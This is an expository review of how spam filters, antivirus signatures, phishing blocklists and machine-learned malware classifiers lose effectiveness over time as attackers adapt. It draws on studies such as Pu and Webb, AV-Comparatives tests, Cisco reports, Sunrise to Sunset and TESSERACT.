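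In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) counted matches separately for each of 495 SpamAssassin tests, so they did not have to guess why developers removed a rule. They borrowed their terms from biology. As Irwin and Friedman quote them, extinction means that a type of spam declines "to zero or near zero" during the study, while co-existence means "a sustained population", particularly through to the end. They labelled a tactic complex if its frequency varied greatly or mixed several trends. They found extinction in 236 tests (48%), co-existence in 64 (13%) and a complex trend in 195 (39%).

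Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages that South African mail servers received between July 2003 and August 2007. They found extinction for 51% of the tests, co-existence for 31% and a complex trend for 18%. The agreement on extinction is weaker evidence than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also count a test as extinct if it was absent throughout. Their archive was also small, averaging 3,385 messages a month against 38,889 in the original study. A tactic that appears in 0.02% of spam would be missing from about half of such months by chance.

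Pu and Webb attributed the extinction of spam techniques to the success of filters. For example, the use of HTML formatting commands to disguise words spread in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Calais Guerra and colleagues thought this explanation fitted their data, because the rules against HTML disguises first appeared in release 3.0.0 in 2004. But that release came out in September, about nine months after the decline began. Version 2.60 is a better candidate because it came out in September 2003 and its release notes mention better detection of "invisible text" and other obfuscation. Spammers may also have been reacting to other filters.

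Calais Guerra and colleagues extended the comparison to all the rules in the six releases they studied. The table shows the share of spam that matched some of these rules before and after the release that introduced them.

| Rule | What it looks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSGID_OUTLOOK_INVALID | A message ID that imitates Microsoft Outlook's but has the wrong form | 23% | 1% |
| INVALID_DATE | A date in the wrong format | 23% | 4% |
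| SUBJ_ALL_CAPS | A subject line in capital letters | 13% | 1% |
| MIME_HTML_ONLY | A message with no plain-text version | 28% | 18% |
| SUBJ_ILLEGAL_CHARS | Characters that the email standard forbids in a subject line | 1% | 5% |
| HELO_DYNAMIC_IPADDR2 | A sending computer whose name suggests a home connection | 1% | 7% |

How hard a tactic is to give up may explain much of the difference. A badly formed message ID is a flaw in the bulk-mailing software. Once the software's author corrects it, every customer with the new version stops matching the rule without losing any sales. Sending spam through home computers is harder to give up. During these years spammers moved to botnets, networks of computers they had taken over, and five of the ten fastest-growing tactics in the paper concern the name a sending computer gives when it connects. Giving up a botnet would have meant finding another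 way to send mail, and a few extra points from one rule were probably not enough to make a spammer do that.

Pu and Webb used forbidden characters in the subject line as their example of co-existence. The tactic became rarer at first, then spread, and declined only after 2008. The suggested explanation is that its use depended on an outside condition that filters did not control. One possibility is spam in languages such as Russian or Chinese, whose characters break the email standard unless the sender's software encodes them.

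Some of the growth figures rest on very little mail. Three of the ten fastest-growing tactics come from release 3.3.0, which the paper dates to June 2009. The project's own release date is 27 January 2010, about a month before the archive ends. Going by the project's date, most of the mail that the paper counts as arriving after the release arrived before it.

### Four kinds of spam

Calais Guerra and colleagues also recorded whether each release would have blocked each message at the usual threshold of 5.0, which gave every message a row of six verdicts. They then used a clustering program to group similar rows. The program set the number of groups automatically and found four. The last row of the table below is calculated from the other rows.

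| Kind of spam | Share of archive | 2.43 | 2.64 | 3.0.0 | 3.1.0 | 3.2.0 | 3.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| "New classical" | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught reliably only by 3.3.0 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed by all six | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole archive | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

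Two kinds of spam stayed common after releases began to catch them. The classical kind became more common around the time of release 2.43, which caught more than half of it, and it was the main kind until release 3.0.0. The new classical kind took over in about 2004. Release 3.2.0 caught practically all of it, but almost three years later it still made up nearly half of all spam. If all spam had come from one opponent who studied each release and adapted to it, each kind would have disappeared soon after a release began to catch it.

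The researchers infer that a filter's many opponents adapt at different speeds. Some spammers change their software soon after a filter blocks them, while others send the same kind of message for years. The half-life formula fits spam poorly because it has one rate for all attacks that can change. Detection would drop early as the fast spammers adapt, then decline slowly over a long period as the others do.

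The developers also adapted selectively. Spam that only release 3.3.0 caught reliably made up less than 10% of each year's total until 2007, when it began to grow, and the next major release added rules against it. The researchers saw a similar pattern in the other groups and concluded that developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. Four groups are too few to establish an exact threshold, but spammers whose methods stay rare may be able to use them unchanged for years before a rule targets them.

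Newer releases also missed some spam that older ones caught. Release 2.64 caught 20% of the spam in the third row of the table, and release 3.2.0 caught none. In the fourth row, detection fell from 33% to zero between the last two releases. A filter can therefore miss a message because its developers dropped an old rule, which helps spammers who return to old tactics.

Each figure in the bottom row mixes spam from before and after the release, so the row does not measure decay. The mix of spam at the end of the archive allows a rough estimate. About 20% was classical and almost 50% new classical, which leaves about 30% for the other two kinds. If each release caught each kind at the same rate in 2010 as in the archive as a whole, release 2.43 would have caught about 20% of the spam of early 2010, release 3.1.0 about 29%, and release 3.2.0 between 70% and 80%.

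On the same assumption, release 2.43 never caught more than 57% of a year's spam, its rate for the kind it handled best. A fall from 57% to 20% in a little over seven years gives a half-life of nearly five years if the floor is zero. The true half-life was probably shorter, since the release probably caught more of each kind when it was new and less by 2010. The estimate also covers only the rules applied to the message itself, at a threshold the developers chose with the outside lookups in mind. It leaves out false alarms. Even so, it suggests that the whole filter may have declined much more slowly than the developers replaced its rules.

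### The case that spam changes slowly

Other evidence from the same period points to slow change. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post on SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason's blog, jmason.ie, tracks one rule's matches in mail from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule matches a particular format of MIME boundary, the line that separates the parts of a message. It matched 17% of the spam in the developers' collection and none of the legitimate mail. The rule entered the project's public code on 16 May 2004, where anyone could read it, but its matches stayed about level until the official release in September. They then declined slowly, and eight months later the rule still matched a good portion of spam.

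Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated copies of bulk-mailing programs and so could not get updates. He also thought SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with the filters of a large provider such as AOL. Both explanations are guesses. The rule isn't typical, because he chose it to show that very successful rules can last, but it shows that a rule can still work a year after it is published.

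Terry Sullivan argued more broadly at a conference in January 2004 that the volatility of spam was a myth. He used the mail of Thomas Juntunen (2004), who explained the data on the mailing list for SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. Juntunen had saved all the spam he received since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, and run it through a SpamAssassin release from December 2003. Calais Guerra and colleagues put the dataset at 2,500 messages, so Sullivan may have used a sample. As far as Juntunen understood, Sullivan analysed which rules fired over time, not the text itself.

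Sullivan used principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few composite ones that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Two composites accounted for 86% of the variation in the rule matches. One accounted for 70% and stayed the same over time, while the other accounted for 16% and changed. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

Skip Montanaro (2004) objected on the same mailing list that the 86% did not show how much spam the two composites would catch. He wrote that an effective filter has to catch more than 99%. His own filter had identified 168,000 spam messages since mid-December, and missing 14% of them would have left him another 23,000 to look at. Sullivan was measuring change rather than detection, so the objection does not refute him, but whether the change counts as slow depends on how much spam a filter has to catch. If a tenth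 of spam changes each year, most of it looks stable, but a filter that has to catch 99% will soon fall short.

Sullivan's method could also miss some kinds of change. A new trick for which SpamAssassin had no rule would not appear in his data. A brief campaign that set off a few rare rules would add little to the total variation, so it could easily end up in the 14% he discarded.

Wang and colleagues examined 5.1 million spam messages directly and found much more change. The messages date from 1998 to mid-2013, before spam could be written by modern language models. A program sorted their vocabulary into ten topics. Business news was the most common topic until 2004. After that, the top topic changed repeatedly, with software, adult products, newsletters, medical products and others each leading at some point, and fake messages about the reader's accounts leading at the end. After 2003, messages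 in several parts became about as common as plain single-part ones, but by the first half of 2013 over 80% of spam was single-part again. The average number of computers that a message passed through to reach the recipient rose from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013.

Wang and colleagues did not run a filter on any of this mail, so their results show how spam changed but not whether filters became less effective. A switch from software to medicines will get a message past a rule that looks for "software" but does not affect a rule that checks the message ID. The choice of ten topics also affects how often the leading topic appears to change.

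Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested a learned filter on the mail of two people, one with about eight months of messages and the other with eleven. They always tested it on the most recent month, but trained it on a single, progressively older month. They measured error as the chance that a random legitimate message gets a higher spam score than a random spam message.

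For the first person, the error rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% when that mail was six or seven months old. For the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, which is within the margin of error. When the filter could read only message bodies, the second person's error rose from 0.02% to 0.1%. The researchers took this to mean that the body of a message changes faster than its headers, perhaps because spammers rewrite their text to get past filters but keep sending it through the same botnets. The first person's results don't clearly support this, since the error roughly tripled for bodies alone but rose by a larger factor for whole messages.

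The findings conflict partly because Martins da Cruz and Cormack measured over months, while Calais Guerra and colleagues measured over years. A header flaw that takes three years to disappear will look stable in an eight-month test.

A filter that adds up many rules can also hide the decay of each one. Suppose a spam message matches five rules worth 2 points each. If two of the rules stop matching, the message still scores 6 and the filter blocks it. If a third stops matching, the score drops to 4 and the message gets through. The detection rate for that kind of spam stays at 100% until the third rule fails, then falls to zero. Mason, Sullivan, and Calais Guerra and colleagues could therefore all be right about what they measured. Measuring each frozen release's detection rate every year, at a fixed rate of false alarms, would show how fast the filter as a whole decayed. The verdicts that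 Calais Guerra and colleagues collected could supply the detection rates, but measuring false alarms would require an equally old archive of legitimate mail.

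## Antivirus signatures and phishing blocklists: loss within hours and days

A spam filter that combines many rules can still block a message that evades several of them. Many antivirus signatures and phishing blocklist entries work alone, each matching a single file or web address that the attacker can easily replace. A list of such rules can miss most new attacks within a day. Antivirus products also contain broader signatures, which catch some previously unseen malware.

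### What a signature matches

The narrowest signature is a file hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. SHA-1 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that begins 2fd4e1c6, but if "cog" replaces "dog", the code begins de9f2c7f. An antivirus program computes the hash of each file it scans and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. Hashes cause very few false alarms because two different files almost never share one by accident. But a malware author can get a new hash by changing one byte in unused space at the end of the file, and the program will work exactly as before.

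A byte signature matches a particular sequence of bytes, such as part of the routine that encrypts a victim's documents. If the sequence is 20 bytes long and the file has 200,000 bytes, changing one byte at random leaves the sequence intact 99.99% of the time, so the signature still matches. A malware author who knows where the sequence is can change a byte inside it, but must avoid breaking the routine. The defender can also let some positions in the sequence match any byte, so that the signature still matches after small changes.

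A generic or heuristic signature tests for traits that many malicious files share. David Harley, who worked for the antivirus company ESET, gave examples in a post on the company's blog, WeLiveSecurity. A packed file looks suspicious, more so if the packer is one that malware authors favour or a customized version, or if the program was already so small that it hardly needed compressing. Changing one byte affects none of these traits. Generic signatures can therefore detect files that the signature writers have never seen, but they also raise more false alarms. Harley noted that many products came very close to treating every packed file as suspicious, including harmless ones.

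### How often malware authors change their files

In its annual cybersecurity report, the network equipment company Cisco (2017) used data from its security products to measure how quickly malware authors replace their files. For six malware families, it recorded how old each file was when detected between November 2015 and late 2016. A list of file hashes compiled a day before detection would miss any file less than a day old. In July 2016, 74% of the files that carried Locky, a type of ransomware, were less than a day old when first detected. For Nemucod, a program that downloads other malware, almost every file that Cisco blocked in September and October was less than a day old.

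The Locky figure counts each distinct file once, no matter how many people received it. If criminals sent a few older files in very large numbers, a day-old list could have stopped much more than 26% of attacks.

Adwind and Kryptik, two malware families that give criminals remote access to a computer, changed more slowly. For much of the year, they circulated in files of many different ages. Cisco's products also took longer to detect them, so criminals probably had less reason to replace files that still worked. In a blog post on the research, Weis and Wigley wrote that criminals keep effective files in use for long periods and that many "new" threats are fresh versions of old ones.

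The clearest change was in Ramnit, a program that steals banking details. Cisco's midyear report (2017) found that for several months Ramnit's operators had mostly used files at least 90 days old, but by April 2017 more than half of their files were less than a day old. Cisco attributed this to defenders getting better at detecting the old files, which would make it a case of adversarial drift. Nemucod's authors made the opposite change that spring and began to use more old files. Cisco suggested that defenders had become better at detecting the new ones. Both explanations are possible, but file ages alone can't confirm either.

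Cisco also measured its time to detection, the delay between malicious code starting to run on a customer's computer and Cisco identifying it as a threat. The median was about 39 hours in November 2015 and 14 hours over the year to October 2016. Cisco (2018) put it at about 4.6 hours for the following year. For Locky alone, time to detection fell from 116 hours to just under five between November 2015 and October 2016. These are a vendor's figures for its own products. They exclude malware that the products recognized at once, which makes the delay look longer, and malware that Cisco never identified, which makes it look shorter. Cisco also adjusted its method during the period.

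Even a five-hour delay gives criminals a reason to keep changing their files, because a file that Cisco identifies in the afternoon may have worked all morning. Polymorphism lets them produce new versions automatically.

### Frozen tests on new malware

A hash list can't catch a file that nobody has seen, so testing products with frozen signatures on newer malware measures how well their broader signatures detect new files. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives used to run such tests regularly. Its *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010) tested 15 antivirus products, using their signatures of 16 August, on 23,237 malicious files that had appeared between 17 and 24 August. The products caught between 37% and 62% of the files, with a median of 56%. They had to recognize the files offline and without running them, according to the laboratory's original report, *Proactive/retrospective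 test* (2010).

The same 15 products did much better in AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010), where they had an internet connection and the files came from the preceding weeks and months. They caught between 96.6% and 99.9% of 917,292 files. The table below shows results for nine of the products in that test and in an earlier frozen test, AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010). The earlier test used signatures from 10 February and 27,271 files that appeared from 11 to 18 February. The numbers in brackets are false alarms on the laboratory's collection of clean files.

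| Product | New files, February 2010 | New files, August 2010 | Files from preceding weeks and months, August 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G DATA | 61% (5) | 62% (15) | 99.9% |
| Panda | 63% (47) | 61% (98) | 99.2% |
| Kaspersky | 59% (5) | 59% (46) | 98.3% |
| Sophos | 32% (4) | 58% (13) | 96.8% |
| F-Secure | 52% (2) | 56% (2) | 99.2% |
| Microsoft | 59% (3) | 52% (3) | 97.6% |
| K7 | 50% (193) | 50% (50) | 96.6% |
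| Avast | 29% (11) | 43% (9) | 99.3% |
| PC Tools | 17% (8) | 37% (6) | 98.1% |

The last column is a poor predictor of how well a product will detect new malware. Avast and F-Secure were nearly equal on older files, but Avast's detection rate on new ones was 13 percentage points lower. Products can reach nearly 100% on older files by adding a signature for each one, and those signatures may fail on the next variant.

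A product that detects more doesn't always raise more false alarms. In August, G DATA caught more of the new files than Panda but raised 15 false alarms to Panda's 98. F-Secure caught five percentage points fewer than Panda and raised 2. AV-Comparatives lowers the awards of products that raise many false alarms, so that vendors can't win by flagging almost everything.

Results also changed considerably between two tests of the same design. In the six months from February to August, Sophos rose from 32% to 58% and PC Tools from 17% to 37%. The products may have improved, or the August malware may have suited their signatures better. February scores ranged from 11% to 63%, but that test included five products whose makers stayed out of the August report. All five scored below 40%, so their absence explains some of the apparent improvement. The median for the 15 products in both tests rose only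 from 52% to 56%.

The length of the August freeze is uncertain too. The report on the frozen test dates the signatures to 16 August, but the report on the older files gives 6 August as the date of the last update. The new files appeared either 1 to 8 days after the last update or 11 to 18 days after it. In February the laboratory also found that some vendors had seen certain files months or even years before others, so a file that was new to one vendor's product could have been known to another's.

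Tests in other years used different designs. In 2008, AV-Comparatives froze 16 products on 4 August and tested them on files that arrived during the rest of the month. Harley described the design but gave no detection rates, and ESET had an interest in the result because its product was the only one to win the top award. The 2009 test used more than 23,000 files from a single week, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009). Avira's product caught the most files, but false alarms kept it from the top award and dropped five other products to the third grade.

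By 2014, AV-Comparatives was also running the files that a product's scan had missed, to see whether the product would stop them by their behaviour. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), it froze 13 products on 7 March and tested them on 1,200 widespread files that appeared shortly afterwards. The products stopped between 57% and 98% of them, and those with a listed false-alarm count had between 1 and 16. AV-Comparatives counted it as half a success when a product asked the user what to do, so eScan scored 85% although it stopped only 71% by itself.

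The rise in Bitdefender's score from 54% in August 2010 to 98% in 2014 doesn't show that its signatures had come to last longer, because the later test gave it a second chance to stop each file and used only one file per variant. A disadvantage of blocking malware by its behaviour is that the program is already running when the product intervenes. In several cases, products warned about some of a program's changes but didn't stop all of them, and AV-Comparatives counted these cases as failures.

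### Why one such test gives no half-life

It is tempting to calculate a half-life from the two August 2010 results. F-Secure caught 99.2% of the older files and 56% of the new ones. If the freeze was on 16 August, the new files appeared on average about 4.5 days later, assuming they were spread evenly over the period. With no floor, the half-life formula gives

h = 4.5 / log2(99.2/56) = 4.5 / 0.825 ≈ 5.5 days

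If the last update was on 6 August, the same calculation gives about 18 days. With a half-life of 5.5 days, F-Secure would have caught about 2% of malware after a month without updates.

The calculation is wrong because the two percentages are for different kinds of files. The 99.2% is for files that vendors had already had weeks or months to collect, and the 56% is for files chosen because they were new. F-Secure might have caught only 56% of new files even on the day of its last update, in which case its detection rate would not have fallen during the freeze. The test measures how well signatures detect new variants. To measure a decline over time, the laboratory would have to compare the same frozen product's results on files from successive weeks.

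Nor does the test measure how much protection a user loses by not updating, because old malware stays in circulation. Suppose a frozen product still catches 99.2% of old files and 56% of new ones. If new files make up a tenth of the malware that reaches the user, the product catches

0.9 × 99.2% + 0.1 × 56% = 94.9%

If they make up four fifths, it catches 64.6%. The overall loss depends on how quickly new files displace old ones, which AV-Comparatives didn't measure in these tests. Cisco's data on file ages suggest that replacement was very fast for Locky and much slower for Ramnit until the spring of 2017.

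### Keeping rules out of the attacker's hands

Antivirus vendors now keep some of their rules on their own servers, and the product on the user's computer checks them over the internet. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) shows how much some products rely on those servers. The laboratory scanned 10,000 malicious files with each of 20 products, first offline and then online, and finally ran, still online, whatever the scans had missed. The last column below shows the share of all files that each product stopped at any stage.

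| Product | Offline scan | Online scan | Stopped in total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.94% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |

Across all 20 products, offline detection ranged from 56.1% to 98.6% and online detection from 88.2% to 99.2%. Every product stopped at least 99.09% of the files when it could also monitor them as they ran. Panda's online scans missed 1,180 files, but only 83 of those infected the computer.

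AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested the products at the beginning of March with their latest updates rather than frozen signatures, so vendors had about four weeks to write signatures for even the newest files. Panda's offline score of 56.1% happens to match the median for new files in August 2010, but the two figures are not comparable. Panda had current updates but no internet connection in 2026, while the products of 2010 faced new files with old signatures.

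According to AV-Comparatives, vendors keep rules in the cloud not only for speed but also because malware authors can't adapt as quickly to rules they don't have. As with spam filters, an author with a copy of the rules can test variants against it in private, but if the rules are on the vendor's servers, he has to show the vendor each variant he tests.

The argument is sound but limited, and the March 2026 test doesn't check it because nobody tried to get past the products. The results also suggest that some products' scans rely little on cloud rules. Bitdefender's scans detected as much offline as online, and its total was almost the same as McAfee's. Shared software may matter more in some cases. AVG and Norton both use Avast's detection engine, and all three products had identical results in every column, so a variant that gets past one may well get past the others.

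AV-Comparatives was more sceptical about the cloud in 2014. Vendors had objected that the frozen tests kept their products from using the cloud, which the laboratory called "a marketing excuse". Even with their cloud features on, some cloud-dependent products still missed some of the test files several weeks later. The testers said that cloud services mostly listed known malware and usually couldn't judge a completely new file. These services may have improved since then. The two positions are compatible, because an online list can deliver a new signature to every user at once and hide it from attackers, even if it can't recognize malware that nobody has reported.

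### Phishing pages and the lists that block them

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another organization to collect passwords. Browsers check the addresses people visit against blocklists such as Google Safe Browsing and warn them if one matches. Like a file hash, an entry for one address is useless against a copy of the page at another. Visitors to the first address also get no blocklist warning until someone lists it.

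Measuring that delay requires knowing when victims arrive. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) determined this from the records of a large financial services company that phishers often imitated. Many phishing pages load images or code from the real company's servers, or send victims to its real website afterwards, so the company's records show who visited a phishing page and when. The study analysed visits to 404,628 phishing addresses between October 2018 and September 2019, and counted an address as detected when it appeared in an industry list or the company's own.

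The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Someone, probably the attacker, tested the page about an hour before the first victim arrived. Detection came almost nine hours after the first victim's visit. By then the pages had received 63% of the visitors whose accounts criminals later misused. Browser warnings then took time to spread. They had reduced the pages' success to about 72% of its earlier level an hour after detection, to 44% after two hours, and to 10% or less after seven.

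The average blocklist entry therefore appeared about 12 hours before visits to the page mostly stopped. The entry still matched the page after that, but hardly anyone was left to warn. A list not updated for two days would probably contain few of the addresses then attracting victims.

Averages are a poor guide to the attacks that did the most harm. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and the biggest campaign in the study ran for 259 days on a legitimate website that criminals had broken into. An old blocklist could have helped against that campaign by blocking the whole site, but this would also have kept out ordinary visitors.

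Oest and colleagues saw only pages that contacted the real company, which covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames targeting it. Their data left out pages that no one reported, so the true delay may be longer than nine hours. Attackers who target other companies might work faster or slower.

Newer studies give very different times because they measure between different events. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 domains that appeared on phishing lists between July 2021 and October 2024. Domains that criminals had registered themselves took a median of 16.3 days from registration to reach a list, but a domain can sit unused for days before anyone puts a phishing page on it. The domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection, although a page can disappear while its domain still works. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites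 a 2018 finding by DomainTools that most newly observed domains became inactive after four hours.

Blocklists can catch many of the phishing pages they initially miss once those pages are reported. In an experiment with pages that used JavaScript to evade detection, *PhishLang* (2024) found that Google Safe Browsing blocked 35% at first and 73% after the researchers reported the ones it missed. For another evasive type, reporting raised detection by Microsoft's SmartScreen from 18% to 86%. But someone has to find and report each address first, and blocking it later doesn't help anyone who has already entered a password.

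A broader rule could avoid that wait by blocking a whole campaign instead of one address. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes an AI system that starts from a single phishing address and writes rules for the other addresses in the same campaign. It identified campaigns a median of 193 hours, or about eight days, before Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, verified them. Verification may come well after the first victims, so this lead doesn't show that the rules would have protected them.

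The system also found 77,391 addresses missing from the researchers' original data. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of about 90 security engines. The paper treats the rest as phishing pages that every engine missed, but some could be harmless pages that the system wrongly flagged. The paper's check for false alarms found none among top-ranking websites, but such a ranking would seldom include the small or new sites that most resemble phishing pages.

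## Malware classifiers: decay over months and years

A learned malware classifier can flag a file that matches no signature. It combines evidence from hundreds or thousands of traits, such as the permissions a phone app requests or the mix of byte values in a Windows program, and a new variant usually keeps most of the old one's traits. When tested without retraining, these classifiers have lost accuracy over months and years rather than hours and days. The size of the loss is uncertain because researchers long used tests that hid it, and even careful tests give very different figures.

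### How random splits hide decay

Published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers have reached 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that such scores were often high largely because of how researchers split their data. Researchers usually used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided a collection at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had been the test set. Suppose a criminal group releases 20 variants of one app in 2016. A random split puts about 18 of them in the training data, which makes the other two easy to detect. A classifier trained and deployed at the end of 2014 would have had none of them in its training data.

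Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints for a realistic test. The first, which applies to any frozen test, is that all the training data must be older than the test data.

The second is that harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. If the malware is from 2012 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, using programming functions that Android introduced in between.

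The third constraint is a realistic share of malware in the test data. For Android, the paper uses 10%, since estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%. The share matters because the F1 score rises with it, just as it does with the share of spam. In one experiment with the dates in the right order but 90% malware in both the training and test sets, a classifier called DREBIN got an F1 score of 0.94. A program that flagged every app in that test set would score 2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.95, so DREBIN's score doesn't show that it hardly ages. With 10% malware in both sets, DREBIN scored 0.58.

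### Area Under Time

To sum up a frozen test in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Here f(k) is the score in test period k, usually the F1 score, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. For F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the two pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7.

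A classifier that scored 0.7 in all three periods would also have an AUT of 0.7, and so would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT measures a classifier's average performance over the test, so a low AUT can mean that the classifier decayed quickly or that it was poor from the first day. Distinguishing the two requires the scores for each period.

The researchers applied all three constraints to 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps. They trained three classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them, without updates, on each month of 2015 and 2016. DREBIN assigns a fixed weight to each of many simple features, such as the system functions and web addresses in an app's code. MaMaDroid classifies apps by how their functions call one another. The third classifier, a deep neural network, uses the same features as DREBIN.

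| Classifier | F1, cross-validation | AUT of F1, 24 months | AUT of precision | AUT of detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Deep neural network | similar to DREBIN | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Missed malware accounts for most of the low scores. Over the two years MaMaDroid raised only 274 false alarms but missed 5,689 malicious apps.

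The best choice also depended on how long the classifier had to last. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months but worse over the full two years. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier like DREBIN relies heavily on a few features that work very well on the training data but may soon go out of date. The neural network combines the same features into new ones, which seem to have lasted longer in this test. Pendlebury and colleagues don't claim that deep learning always ages better.

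Decay explains only part of the gap between the first two columns. In cross-validation, the classifiers trained on nine tenths of the apps from all three years, but in the frozen test they trained only on the apps from 2014. MaMaDroid also flagged too few apps as malware. When the researchers raised the share of malware in its 2014 training data from 10% to 50%, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53 without any newer data. It then missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

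These results are for apps and classifiers from a decade ago. The constraints remain more useful than the scores, and later researchers have built datasets that satisfy them.

### Lucky years and other accidents of the data

Datasets that satisfy all three constraints can still produce different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared five classifiers on two such Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, for the years 2014 to 2018. The classifiers consistently scored higher on APIGraph.

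Results also varied within a single collection. The researchers trained each classifier on one year and calculated its AUT over the next, then moved both years forward and repeated the test. The table gives the AUT of the F1 score for four of the classifiers on the Transcendent collection.

| Classifier | Trained 2014, tested 2015 | Trained 2015, tested 2016 | Trained 2016, tested 2017 | Trained 2017, tested 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
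|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

MalScan was the best of the four on the last pair of years but worse than DREBIN on the other three pairs, so the ranking depends on which years are tested. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. A training year may happen to prepare a classifier unusually well for what follows, or little may change in the test year. Their remedy is the Average Area Under Time (A-AUT), which is the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over successive pairs of training and test periods, shown in the last two columns. By this measure, DREBIN is slightly ahead of DeepDrebin, and its results vary less.

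The averaged measure makes comparisons between classifiers fairer, but four pairs of years is a small sample. All four classifiers had their worst or second-worst year in 2017 or 2016 and their best in 2018, so the differences between years probably come more from the apps in the collection than from the classifiers.

Chow and colleagues also found that where apps come from can matter more than their age. In a test with no time gap, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.78 when its training and test apps all came from Google Play, but only 0.27 when it was trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from other markets. A researcher whose later apps come from a different market could easily mistake such a drop for decay.

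How apps are dated and when they are collected can also distort measurements of decay. Many Android studies date an app by the recorded time of the last change to its code, which an attacker can fake, and old malware often reappears in markets years after it was built. The researchers rebuilt the Transcendent collection twice, once from the apps that AndroZoo held in 2019 and once from those it held in 2025. The second version contained more malware from already familiar families in the test years 2017 and 2018. Collecting the apps later would thus make the same period look less novel, and a frozen classifier might seem to age more slowly.

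### Sixteen monthly models at Sophos

A frozen test needs a correct label for every file, which is expensive at the scale of an antivirus company's daily intake. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, Harang and Ducau (2018), who worked at the antivirus company Sophos, avoided this problem by measuring how similar new files were to those an old model was trained on.

For each of the 16 months from January 2017 to April 2018, the researchers collected 3 million Windows program files that a threat-intelligence service had first seen that month. About 70% were harmless. They trained a separate neural network on each month's files, then ran it on the files from every later month. The January 2017 network therefore scored files up to 15 months newer than its training files.

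An ordinary neural network's probabilities are a poor guide to whether an input is unlike its training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a whale as one or the other, possibly with high probability. Harang and Ducau used a design that gives each class several outputs instead of one. In training, the outputs for the correct class share a fixed total but all have the same target, and they end up equal only on files similar to the training data. The network multiplies them, so any difference between them lowers the result. With two outputs for "malicious", values of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, where the factor of 4 scales the result for equal outputs to 1. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.36. The model's confidence in a file is the sum of its results for "malicious" and "harmless".

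The monthly figures were noisy but had clear trends. The share of files with a confidence of 0.1 or less rose by 0.34 percentage points a month, while the share with a confidence of 0.9 or more fell by 1.34 points a month. The share in between must therefore have grown by about 1 point a month.

Harang and Ducau interpreted the 1 point as the rate at which new malware arrived and the 4 points as the rate at which old, well-known families disappeared. On this reading, a model decays mainly because the malware it was trained on goes out of circulation, and malware authors produce little that differs from its training data.

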